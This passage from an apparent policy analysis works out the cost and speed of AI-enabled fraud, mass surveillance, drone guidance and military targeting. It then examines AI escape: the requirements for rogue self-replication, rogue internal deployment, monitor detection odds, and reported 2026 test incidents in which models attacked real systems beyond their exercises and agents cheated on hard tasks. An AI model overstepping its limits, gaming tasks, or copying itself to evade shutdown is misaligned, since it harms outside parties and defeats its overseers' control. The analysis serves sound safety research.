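| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
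| Technical or customer support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 798 | 7 | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3% |

These shares are a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI. They depend on what victims noticed, and the FBI says many don't realise that AI played a part. A victim can't know, for example, that a scammer used ChatGPT to translate a message. A complaint can also mention AI even if AI didn't cause the loss, so a fake investment that claims to use AI for trading might count. The category is new in the 2025 report, so there is no trend to examine.

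The evidence on cloned voices is just as uncertain. Victims reported a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Yet Puri cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which a quarter of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Both figures can be true if most attempts fail or go unreported. The survey also includes acquaintances' experiences, which raises the total. If each person answered for themselves and 20 others, and the cases were independent, the result would be the same if only 1.4% of adults had experienced a scam themselves.

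### What an AI caller costs

Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning people had received. Given their success rates, the average cost of a call, successful or not, was just under 40 cents. At twelve calls an hour, the automated caller would cost about $4.60 an hour, so a human caller paid less than that would be cheaper.

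Those were 2024 prices. For each of the 20 replies in a call, a model might read 1,000 tokens and write 30. At the late-September price of OpenAI's small model Luna, that would cost about a quarter of a cent for the whole call, so speech and the telephone line would make up nearly all of the cost.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than hosted models, but falling prices may have changed that. Suppose a worker chats with 30 victims and sends each of them 50 messages a day. If a model replaced that worker and read 5,000 tokens for each message, Luna would cost about 77 cents a day, probably less than the worker's food, and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $15.

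Neither sum is large compared with the possible gain. Reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud average about $117,000 per complaint in the FBI's figures, although people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it. Chatting with 100 people for 60 days through GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $3,100, so one loss of that size would cover the cost many times over.

AI could increase the number of fraudulent conversations even where it saves little money on each one. The savings alone might not increase fraud much if labour is such a small part of the cost. But criminal groups traffic thousands of people to do this work, which suggests that willing workers are hard to find. Models can also work in many languages, and they don't need a compound that police can raid.

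The later stages would be harder to expand. Senior staff still handle the final request for money, and insiders consider that work too important to leave to a model. Some frauds also need people to collect the proceeds in person. The FBI received about 725 complaints about scams in which couriers picked up gold or cash, with losses of $312 million.

### Bank delays and call-back checks

A bank can hold a payment for a day, and a person can call back on a number they already know. These checks work equally well against fast models, slow models and human callers, and they don't require anyone to recognise an artificial voice.

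Banks can sometimes stop a payment after the victim has sent it. In 2025, the FBI asked them to freeze money in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank knew about the account from an earlier fraud and asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be false. The sending bank then recalled the money.

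The amount frozen was only about 3% of all reported losses. Many victims notice the fraud too late for a freeze, and more than half of the losses were in complaints that involved cryptocurrency. A bank can delay a customer's purchase of cryptocurrency, but it can't recall the coins once the customer has sent them to a scammer. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, so the need to move money this way has not limited scammers much so far.

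Call-back checks are also less useful against long scams, because there is no real person to call and the victim wants the payment to go through. But a scam that takes weeks gives other people time to step in. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the operation saved them $226 million.

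## Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons

Fraudsters only have to read the replies they get, but a government that wants to watch a whole population has to read everyone's messages, and new ones arrive every day. The obstacle is the volume of text, since hardly any of these messages need an instant reaction. An armed drone has to react within a fraction of a second, but a small, cheap chip can do the necessary calculation.

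### Reading the messages of 100 million people

Suppose a government wants a model to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. That is about 750 words per person, or five minutes of speech.

100 million people × 1,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens a day

This averages about 1.2 million tokens per second over a day. Each day's messages are new, so the discount for cached text doesn't apply. The table uses OpenAI's prices and, for an open-weight model, the off-peak price in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

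| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $800,000 | $292 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $200,000 | $73 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.66 | $66,000 | $24 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $10,000 | $3.7 million |

If the model also wrote 20 tokens about each person, such as a score and a short reason, Astra would cost another $80,000 a day and Luna another $1,000. OpenAI's batch service would halve these costs. A government might not need the most expensive model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Sol equal to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model in September, at about 15% of the cost per task.

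Phone calls cost more to analyse than written messages because software must first transcribe them. The cheapest transcription model on OpenAI's September price list cost $0.003 a minute. Transcribing five minutes of calls a day from each person would cost $1.5 million, almost twice as much as having GPT-6.2 Astra read the transcripts. A government could probably reduce that cost by running its own speech recogniser.

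The same reading would take about 96,000 slow machines, each running at 12 tokens per second. Three of the 72-chip racks that Epoch AI analysed would be enough, even if they process input no faster than they generate output.

One slow machine can read about a million tokens a day, or 1,000 tokens from each of 1,000 people. That would cover the organisers of a protest movement or the staff of a newspaper. A watcher who already has a chosen group's messages could therefore monitor that group on slow hardware, though not a whole country.

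### A cheap filter before a strong model

One day's messages often mean little without the earlier ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra reread everyone's last 30 days each day, the bill would rise to $24 million a day. It is much cheaper to have a small model read everything new and pass selected people to the strong one:

daily cost = cost of the filter + (people passed on × tokens read about each × price per token of the strong model)

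Businesses already divide ordinary work this way. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, suggests Luna for routine extraction and summarising and Astra for the hardest jobs. In the table, Luna reads 1,000 tokens from each person, for a total of $10,000 a day. For each person Luna passes on, Astra reads either the same 1,000 tokens or 30 days of messages.

| Share passed on | People | Total per day, 1,000 tokens each | Total per day, 30,000 tokens each |
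|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | $10,800 | $34,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | $18,000 | $250,000 |
| 10% | 10 million | $90,000 | $2.4 million |

Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, has used small models in a similar way. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the models transcribe and translate conversations, sort them, and pick out people who express anger at the occupation. The unit was also training a large model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about particular people. It was unclear in March 2025 whether the army had started using the large model.

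Filtering saves money but produces many false alarms when the people a government wants are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million people are wanted. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else passes on 900 wanted people and about a million others. If the strong model has the same error rates, the final list contains 810 wanted people and about 10,000 others. Only 7.5% of the list is correct, and checking it at half an hour per person would take about 680 analysts a full working day. The list would contain even more false alarms if both models misread the same jokes and slang.

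A government that doesn't mind arresting the wrong people can skip the checking. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion is often enough to hold a Palestinian without charge, and that the models' main effect in the West Bank was to increase arrests. One said that sometimes a commander simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

### Why governments rarely have to use slow hardware

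Many national governments can afford even the most expensive option in the first table, and several already have access to fast models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that US defence and security agencies were using Claude extensively, including on classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The Conversation's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* (2026) describes large federal investments in AI-driven analysis of surveillance data.

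Providers can refuse particular uses, but a government they refuse may still have fast machines. In his statement, Amodei rejects the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model, according to +972 Magazine, but the Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud services after the Guardian and its partners revealed that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the Guardian's account, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), the unit collected millions of calls a day.

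A government that loses its AI provider can still run an open-weight model on its own servers. Export controls may make the newest chips harder for some countries to get, but the example needs only a few racks of hardware.

Few private groups could obtain 100 million people's messages, but governments can intercept communications and require companies to hand over records. Amodei points out that the US government can also buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

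### What language models add to surveillance

Mass surveillance is much older than language models. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes SOMALGET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. By 2013 the agency also had sophisticated tools for searching what it intercepted. One could therefore argue that cheap inference changes little.

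But collecting conversations is much easier than understanding them. Schneier (2023) calls collecting them surveillance and understanding them spying, and argues that AI makes spying possible on the scale of surveillance. Before language models, spying took a lot of people. According to an earlier Just Security article, a US Army programme in the Vietnam era used 1,500 agents to keep files on 100,000 Americans. Reading 1,000 tokens a day about each of those people would now cost $10 a day on Luna or $800 a day on GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents also had to gather the information, so the comparison covers only part of their work.

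Language models also find things that older searches miss. When asked who is organising a protest, a model can identify someone who never uses the word "protest". It can combine information from thousands of documents and interpret slang or indirect hints. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) cites studies in which models matched anonymous forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles and guessed people's incomes, locations and native languages. An ordinary person could do some of this with enough time, but a government could rarely spare an analyst for each citizen.

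Some legal protections depend on older search methods. Under the NSA's main foreign surveillance programme, certain restrictions apply when an analyst searches for an American by name or email address, and the system records the search. A model that searches by meaning can find the same person without anyone typing their name or address. Reports usually hide Americans' identities, but a model may be able to work them out from context.

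Employees can also refuse to take part in an abuse of power, or tell a journalist about it. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI agents replace the staff of the US tax authority. The agency's leaders could order audits of their political enemies. Each agent might see only an ordinary case, while a human auditor who reads the news might notice the pattern.

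Nobody knows how accurately such systems would predict what people will do. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone who never carries out an attack, the model may have been wrong, or something may have prevented the attack. A government could act on such predictions for years without learning how many were false.

### Guiding a drone on its final approach

The AI on most armed drones is a small vision model that finds and follows objects in camera images and writes no text. In Ukraine, pilots normally steer small attack drones using live video, but electronic jamming often breaks the link just before impact. In *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan describes TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, even without the link.

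A drone flying at an assumed 25 metres per second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. If its camera takes 30 images per second, the chip has 33 milliseconds to process each one, during which the drone moves less than a metre. If a hosted model took one second to answer, the drone would have moved 25 metres since the image was taken, and it couldn't reach the model without a radio link. A slow machine running GLM-5.2 would produce at most a few words during the 20-second flight.

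A vision model small enough for this work can run on cheap hardware. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) prices a guidance module at about $70, and United24 Media puts a complete drone with TFL-1 at $448. Preliminary data from one brigade showed hit rates rising from 20% to 80%, although that may not be typical. Breaking Defense (2025) similarly estimates that AI guidance makes a drone three or four times as likely to hit. It also suggests that fitting half of Ukraine's new drones with guidance could increase their killing power twelvefold. If the number of drones stayed the same, there would be only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits, because the other half would be no more accurate than before.

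These systems are now in large-scale use. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* that deliveries of 50,000 drones with a guidance computer called Skynode S began in July. The operator selects the target on the camera image, and the drone then follows the target and flies into it without further steering.

A fully autonomous weapon would also choose the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington research institute CSIS, said that full autonomy was still an aspiration in Ukraine and that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. A later CSIS report, which its author Kateryna Bondar discusses on The AI Policy Podcast, claims that Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous system in combat.

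Amodei considers the best current AI models too unreliable for autonomous weapons. That is a reason not to put Claude in charge of a weapon, but a less capable vision model can already select a vehicle by its shape. A military willing to accept that model's mistakes wouldn't need a frontier model.

### Why swarms multiply the hardware

Drones that might lose contact with each other can't share a processor as the users of a data centre do, so every drone needs its own, and an attack drone destroys its processor along with itself. The cost therefore rises in proportion to the number of drones:

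cost of guidance = number of drones × price of one module

At $70 each, modules for 10,000 drones cost $700,000. The other published figures are higher. United24 Media reports a $50 million American contract for 33,000 Skynode S modules, or about $1,500 each. At that price, 10,000 modules would cost $15 million. The contract may include other work, since The Decoder prices the module alone at several hundred dollars.

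Drones in a swarm also have to coordinate. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) distinguishes the jobs each drone does alone, such as recognising images, avoiding collisions and locking onto a target, from communicating with other drones and dividing up tasks. Dividing up tasks can take seconds, and an ordinary program can do it without a language model. A large model could help plan the whole attack beforehand, when there is more time.

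### Choosing targets in the Iran war

Military planning can take hours or months, so it suits large language models better than flying a drone does. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the American military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

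Language models could match that pace cheaply. If GPT-6.2 Astra read 100,000 tokens of reports about each of 1,000 targets and wrote a 5,000-token summary for each, the reading would cost $800 in total and the writing $200. Finishing within a day would require a combined output of 58 tokens per second. A slow machine that reads 12 tokens per second and writes 0.42 could prepare about four summaries a day, so 1,000 would take almost eight months.

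Eight months might be acceptable before a war, because buildings don't move and planners can list them in advance. Fast inference matters more for targets that move or are discovered only after the fighting begins. Even then, a faster supply of targets has limited value. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, the US commander in the region had reported that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

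People have to review the targets too. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets a day would occupy about 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. That isn't many for the US military, although the work requires training. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators actually have very little time to review each target. More computing power would produce more targets for them to review.

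On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. US officials have confirmed to reporters that the US was involved, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Both claims could be true, but neither would show whether a better check would have prevented the strike.

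The role of language models in the strikes is even less certain. Two days before the war began, Amodei wrote that the US military used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. This doesn't establish that Claude helped choose the school or any other target.

Automated targeting doesn't require a language model. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to list tens of thousands of people who shared characteristics with known militants. +972 Magazine reports that Lavender had a known error rate of 10% and that human approval was often a "rubber stamp". Deadly mistakes can also happen without AI, as in 1988, when the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

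Large models add the ability to compare a new written report with years of old ones, answer a commander's questions and draft the case for a strike. This lets a small staff propose many more targets. The models could also look for evidence against a strike, such as a sign that a building has become a school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its procedures since Minab and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

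## AI systems that escape or act against their developers

In all the threats so far, people decide what the AI is for. Some researchers also worry about AI systems that act against the wishes of the companies that built them. A model might copy itself to outside machines and keep running there, or it might misbehave inside its developer's data centre. AI could also speed up AI research so much that people lose track of what their own systems are doing. An escaped copy might have to run on slow hardware, but a model that stays with its developer has some of the fastest hardware in the world.

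### What an escaped copy would need

METR calls the escape scenario rogue replication. Copies of a model that nobody controls obtain computers, support themselves and multiply. That takes four things:

1. Weights: a copy of the model's parameters, also called weights, has to get out of the developer's control.
2. Hardware: the copy needs machines with enough memory and speed to run it.
3. Income: it has to pay for those machines, unless it uses other people's without permission.
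4. Survival: it has to make new copies at least as fast as people find and shut down the old ones.

According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary of METR's analysis, authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue AI copies. This is a forecast, and nobody has reported finding such a group. METR still gave a specific replication test lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptability, which a copy would need anyway to keep running.

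Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so it doesn't have to escape from anywhere. A closed model would have to get its parameters off its developer's servers, and the file may be very large. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but one with ten trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes at four bits each. If it had to read about 3% of its parameters for every token, as GLM-5.2 does, Sleeping Robots' SSD would need 51 seconds per token, so the model would write about 1,700 tokens a day. A copy on a home computer is therefore much more likely to be an open-weight model, which its pursuers can also download.

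In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the abilities a model needs to replicate itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups with ten attempts at each task, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI later reported that the best models' success rate on replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests cover the steps separately in controlled environments, so they don't show that a model could complete the whole sequence while people tried to stop it.

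An accident provides some evidence about whether a lack of money would stop an AI system. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had entered real systems during tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to pay for a number, partly by looking for cryptocurrency, and failed. It then found a free way to get an address. A lack of money didn't stop the model in this case, but a computer that can run a large model for months costs far more than an email account.

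### How much work a copy could do

The table gives a rough estimate of a copy's output based on AISI's figures for how many tokens a task needs, using one million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and one billion for one that takes a week. The estimate assumes that the model writes 1.4% of these tokens, the upper limit calculated earlier for Claude Opus on a simulated network attack. The table also shows how long a copy takes to write 1.4 million tokens, the upper limit for one complete run of that attack.

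| Speed | Tokens written per day | Hour-long task | 1.4 million tokens | Week-long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 tokens per second | 34,560 | 10 hours | 41 days | 405 days |
| 4 tokens per second | 345,600 | 58 minutes | 4 days | 41 days |
| 40 tokens per second | 3.5 million | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 4 days |

At 40 tokens per second, one copy does a week-long task in a little over half the time a person would take, but at 0.4 tokens per second it takes more than a year. Reading new text and correcting mistakes would add to these times, and writing probably makes up a larger share of short tasks.

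### Whether a copy could pay for itself

An escaped copy of an open-weight model would offer customers the same work as a hosting company at a higher price. A home computer that costs $3,000, lasts three years and draws 100 watts costs about $3.10 a day. At 0.4 tokens per second, that comes to $90 per million tokens written, while hosts sell GLM-5.2's output for at most $4.40. If a much better machine wrote 40 tokens per second, cost $30,000 and drew 1,500 watts, its output would still cost about $9.50 per million.

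The copy could make money from work that hosts refuse to do, such as fraud. One investment fraud of the average size reported to the FBI, about $117,000, would cover expenses of $3.10 a day for a century. But the copy would have to complete the fraud itself, and human scammers don't trust models with the final request for money. It would also need a way to receive the money and spend it on hardware. Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to stop a rogue system from buying or renting computers, and no public test has measured this.

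A copy that runs on other people's machines without permission has no hardware bill, but it has to move whenever an owner notices. Whether the number of copies grows then depends on:

new copies per copy = average time before shutdown ÷ time to make one new copy

A population of self-copying AI systems grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. Nobody knows how many tokens a copy would need to generate to set up another. If it needed 1.4 million and survived for 30 days on average, it would make about 0.7 new copies at 0.4 tokens per second, 7 at 4 tokens per second, and 74 at 40 tokens per second. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the population would grow only at the fastest of these three speeds.

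These calculations suggest that copies on slow home computers would die out unless people took a very long time to find them, while copies on good servers could multiply quickly. People hunting for slow copies could also use hosted models that run about a hundred times as fast. But a defence that relies on finding copies within a month fails on machines that nobody checks, so the surviving copies would be on those machines.

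### Misbehaviour inside the developer's systems

A model that never leaves its developer's data centre avoids most of these problems, because its weights are already on fast machines and the developer pays for the electricity. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for AI agents that run on a company's computers without its knowledge or permission. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 chips can produce 400,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 1% of one rack could support a hundred agents at 40 tokens per second each. Matching their output would take 10,000 home computers running at 0.4 tokens per second each.

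METR examined this risk in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered mid-February to mid-March 2026. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment*, a summary of the results, reports that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not made them robust. The study drew on 44 documented cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer wants. It left out indirect ways AI could weaken human control.

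An agent could have an ordinary reason to take extra computing power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, and that more computing power can help with this. METR found that agents often cheated on its hardest tasks, and according to URIBurner, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Although the cheating is well documented, it is still conjecture that agents would go from cheating on a test to secretly taking over part of a data centre.

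### The 2026 incidents

The incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests.

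Four models were involved, in seven runs altogether:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
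- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same session, it usually continued the attack.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to end its task.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as an explanation for the model's behaviour. But when Anthropic's researchers edited the record to make the real internet easier to recognise, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reading of the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

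This is evidence that models can do real damage outside the limits of a task, but it is weaker evidence about escape. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between copies and no attempts at concealment. The models had also been told to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

Configuration mistakes can't explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which AISI deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also notes OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

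In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour, and it had no warning of the incidents from its earlier tests.

Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the models had written continuously at 35 tokens per second, a machine writing 0.4 tokens per second would have needed between five weeks and four months per run. The true difference would have been smaller because the models had to wait for other programs.

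### Why METR thought the risk was low

In 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July. Anthropic considers a catastrophe more likely to come from use of its models inside the company, where hardware is least likely to be a limit, than from customers' use.

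METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

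METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing. Readers can't check the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, some of which made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

If models' limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection will shrink as they improve. The evidence on monitoring is mixed. In a progress report, METR (2026) judged that defeating Anthropic's monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But one of its tools for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

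### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers already use large numbers of fast agents for their own research, with full permission. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps improve the next one faster, until nobody has time to check whether each new system is safe.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

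An increase in agents' activity is easier to measure than an increase in useful research. In September, OpenAI reported that its research department ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday. That figure counts running time, so it could rise even if the agents discovered nothing (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's attempt to measure AI's effect on the pace of AI progress. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. If the increase is divided in proportion, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

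Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the main estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration has therefore been measured, but with a large margin of error, and the share due to AI is closer to an informed judgement.

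The result still surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a forecast by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes a speculative extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

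A simple formula shows why partial automation has limited effects. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ s)

If AI did 46% of all research work instantly, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. If AI did that share at only twice human speed, research would go about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on selected tasks, so it can't be used as the share of research that AI does. These estimates also assume that people gain nothing from running many projects at once.

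Earlier in the year, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this threat.

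### Why slow hardware can't support it

By the estimate above, a model running at 0.4 tokens per second would take 20 to 40 hours to do a task that takes a person two to four hours. Researchers would usually do better to do it themselves. Adding more slow machines would help only with tasks that don't depend on each other, and researchers often choose the next experiment based on the result of the last one.

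OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At $40 per million output tokens, that would buy up to 60 million tokens, or 694 per second averaged over 24 hours. Even if only 2% of the spending went to new output and the rest to rereading, the agents would write 14 tokens per second. Matching that rate would take 35 machines per researcher, each running at 0.4 tokens per second. Udinmwen puts the highest daily use at $23,000, almost ten times the median.

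Companies may also get more out of the same model than their customers do. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users. The figure is loose, but tests of public models can easily miss such a difference. Companies still have a limited number of chips, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that using more inference for each copy of a model leaves room for fewer copies. New models also have to be trained, and experiments on training need data-centre chips even if the ideas come from a slow machine.

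### Does slowness give people time?

One argument for limiting fast hardware is that slow AI gives people time to notice a problem and respond. Work that takes ten hours at 40 tokens per second takes 41 days at 0.4. In those weeks, an administrator might install an update, an owner might wonder why a computer is so busy, or a bank might question a payment.

But a system does not need to run fast if nobody is looking for it. For example, the Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the transcripts. Even the slowest version of the runs described above, which takes four months, would have ended well before then. The example is imperfect because the model was not trying to stay hidden and the run was over long before anyone searched the records.

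How much time helps depends on how people detect the system. If there is a constant chance p of discovery each day, then:

chance of staying undiscovered = (1 − p)ᵈᵃʸˢ

| Chance of discovery per day | After 4 days | After 41 days | After 405 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |
| 1% | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 5% | 81% | 13% | almost 0% |

If an AI system has a 1% chance of being discovered each day, slowing a week-long task from 40 tokens per second to 0.4 lowers its chance of finishing undiscovered from 96% to 2%. Slowing the task only delays it if there is no chance of discovery.

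Detection can also depend on how many actions the system takes. If a monitor examines every action, a task with a thousand actions gives it a thousand chances to detect the system, whether the task takes a day or a year. But a slower system gives people longer to respond to an alarm before its next action. No published experiment seems to have compared detection of the same agent at different speeds, so both sides of this argument rest mainly on reasoning.

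Overseers also need fast inference. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the first scan. If each flagged transcript contained 10,000 tokens, the review covered 92 billion. A home computer reading 12 tokens per second would need 243 years to process them, while a rack reading 400,000 per second would need less than three days. Slowing all AI hardware would also slow this kind of checking.

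Noticing a problem is only useful if people can still undo the damage. Anthropic's Risk Report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. A company can shut down a rogue deployment that has only used computing time, but it can't take back weights that have spread to private machines. Extra weeks to notice a problem are most valuable before an irreversible step like this.

Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development so that safety research can keep up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Slower development would give researchers more time to study each model, even if every copy still ran at full speed.

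## What limits on chips and computing power would prevent

A law can put duties on developers whose models took a lot of computing to train. It can also restrict where fast chips go, make cloud companies check who rents their machines, or cap how much hardware one owner may have. These measures restrict different quantities, so they affect different threats. None of them directly restricts whether people can download a capable model, which matters most to a patient user with a slow machine.

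### Training-compute thresholds

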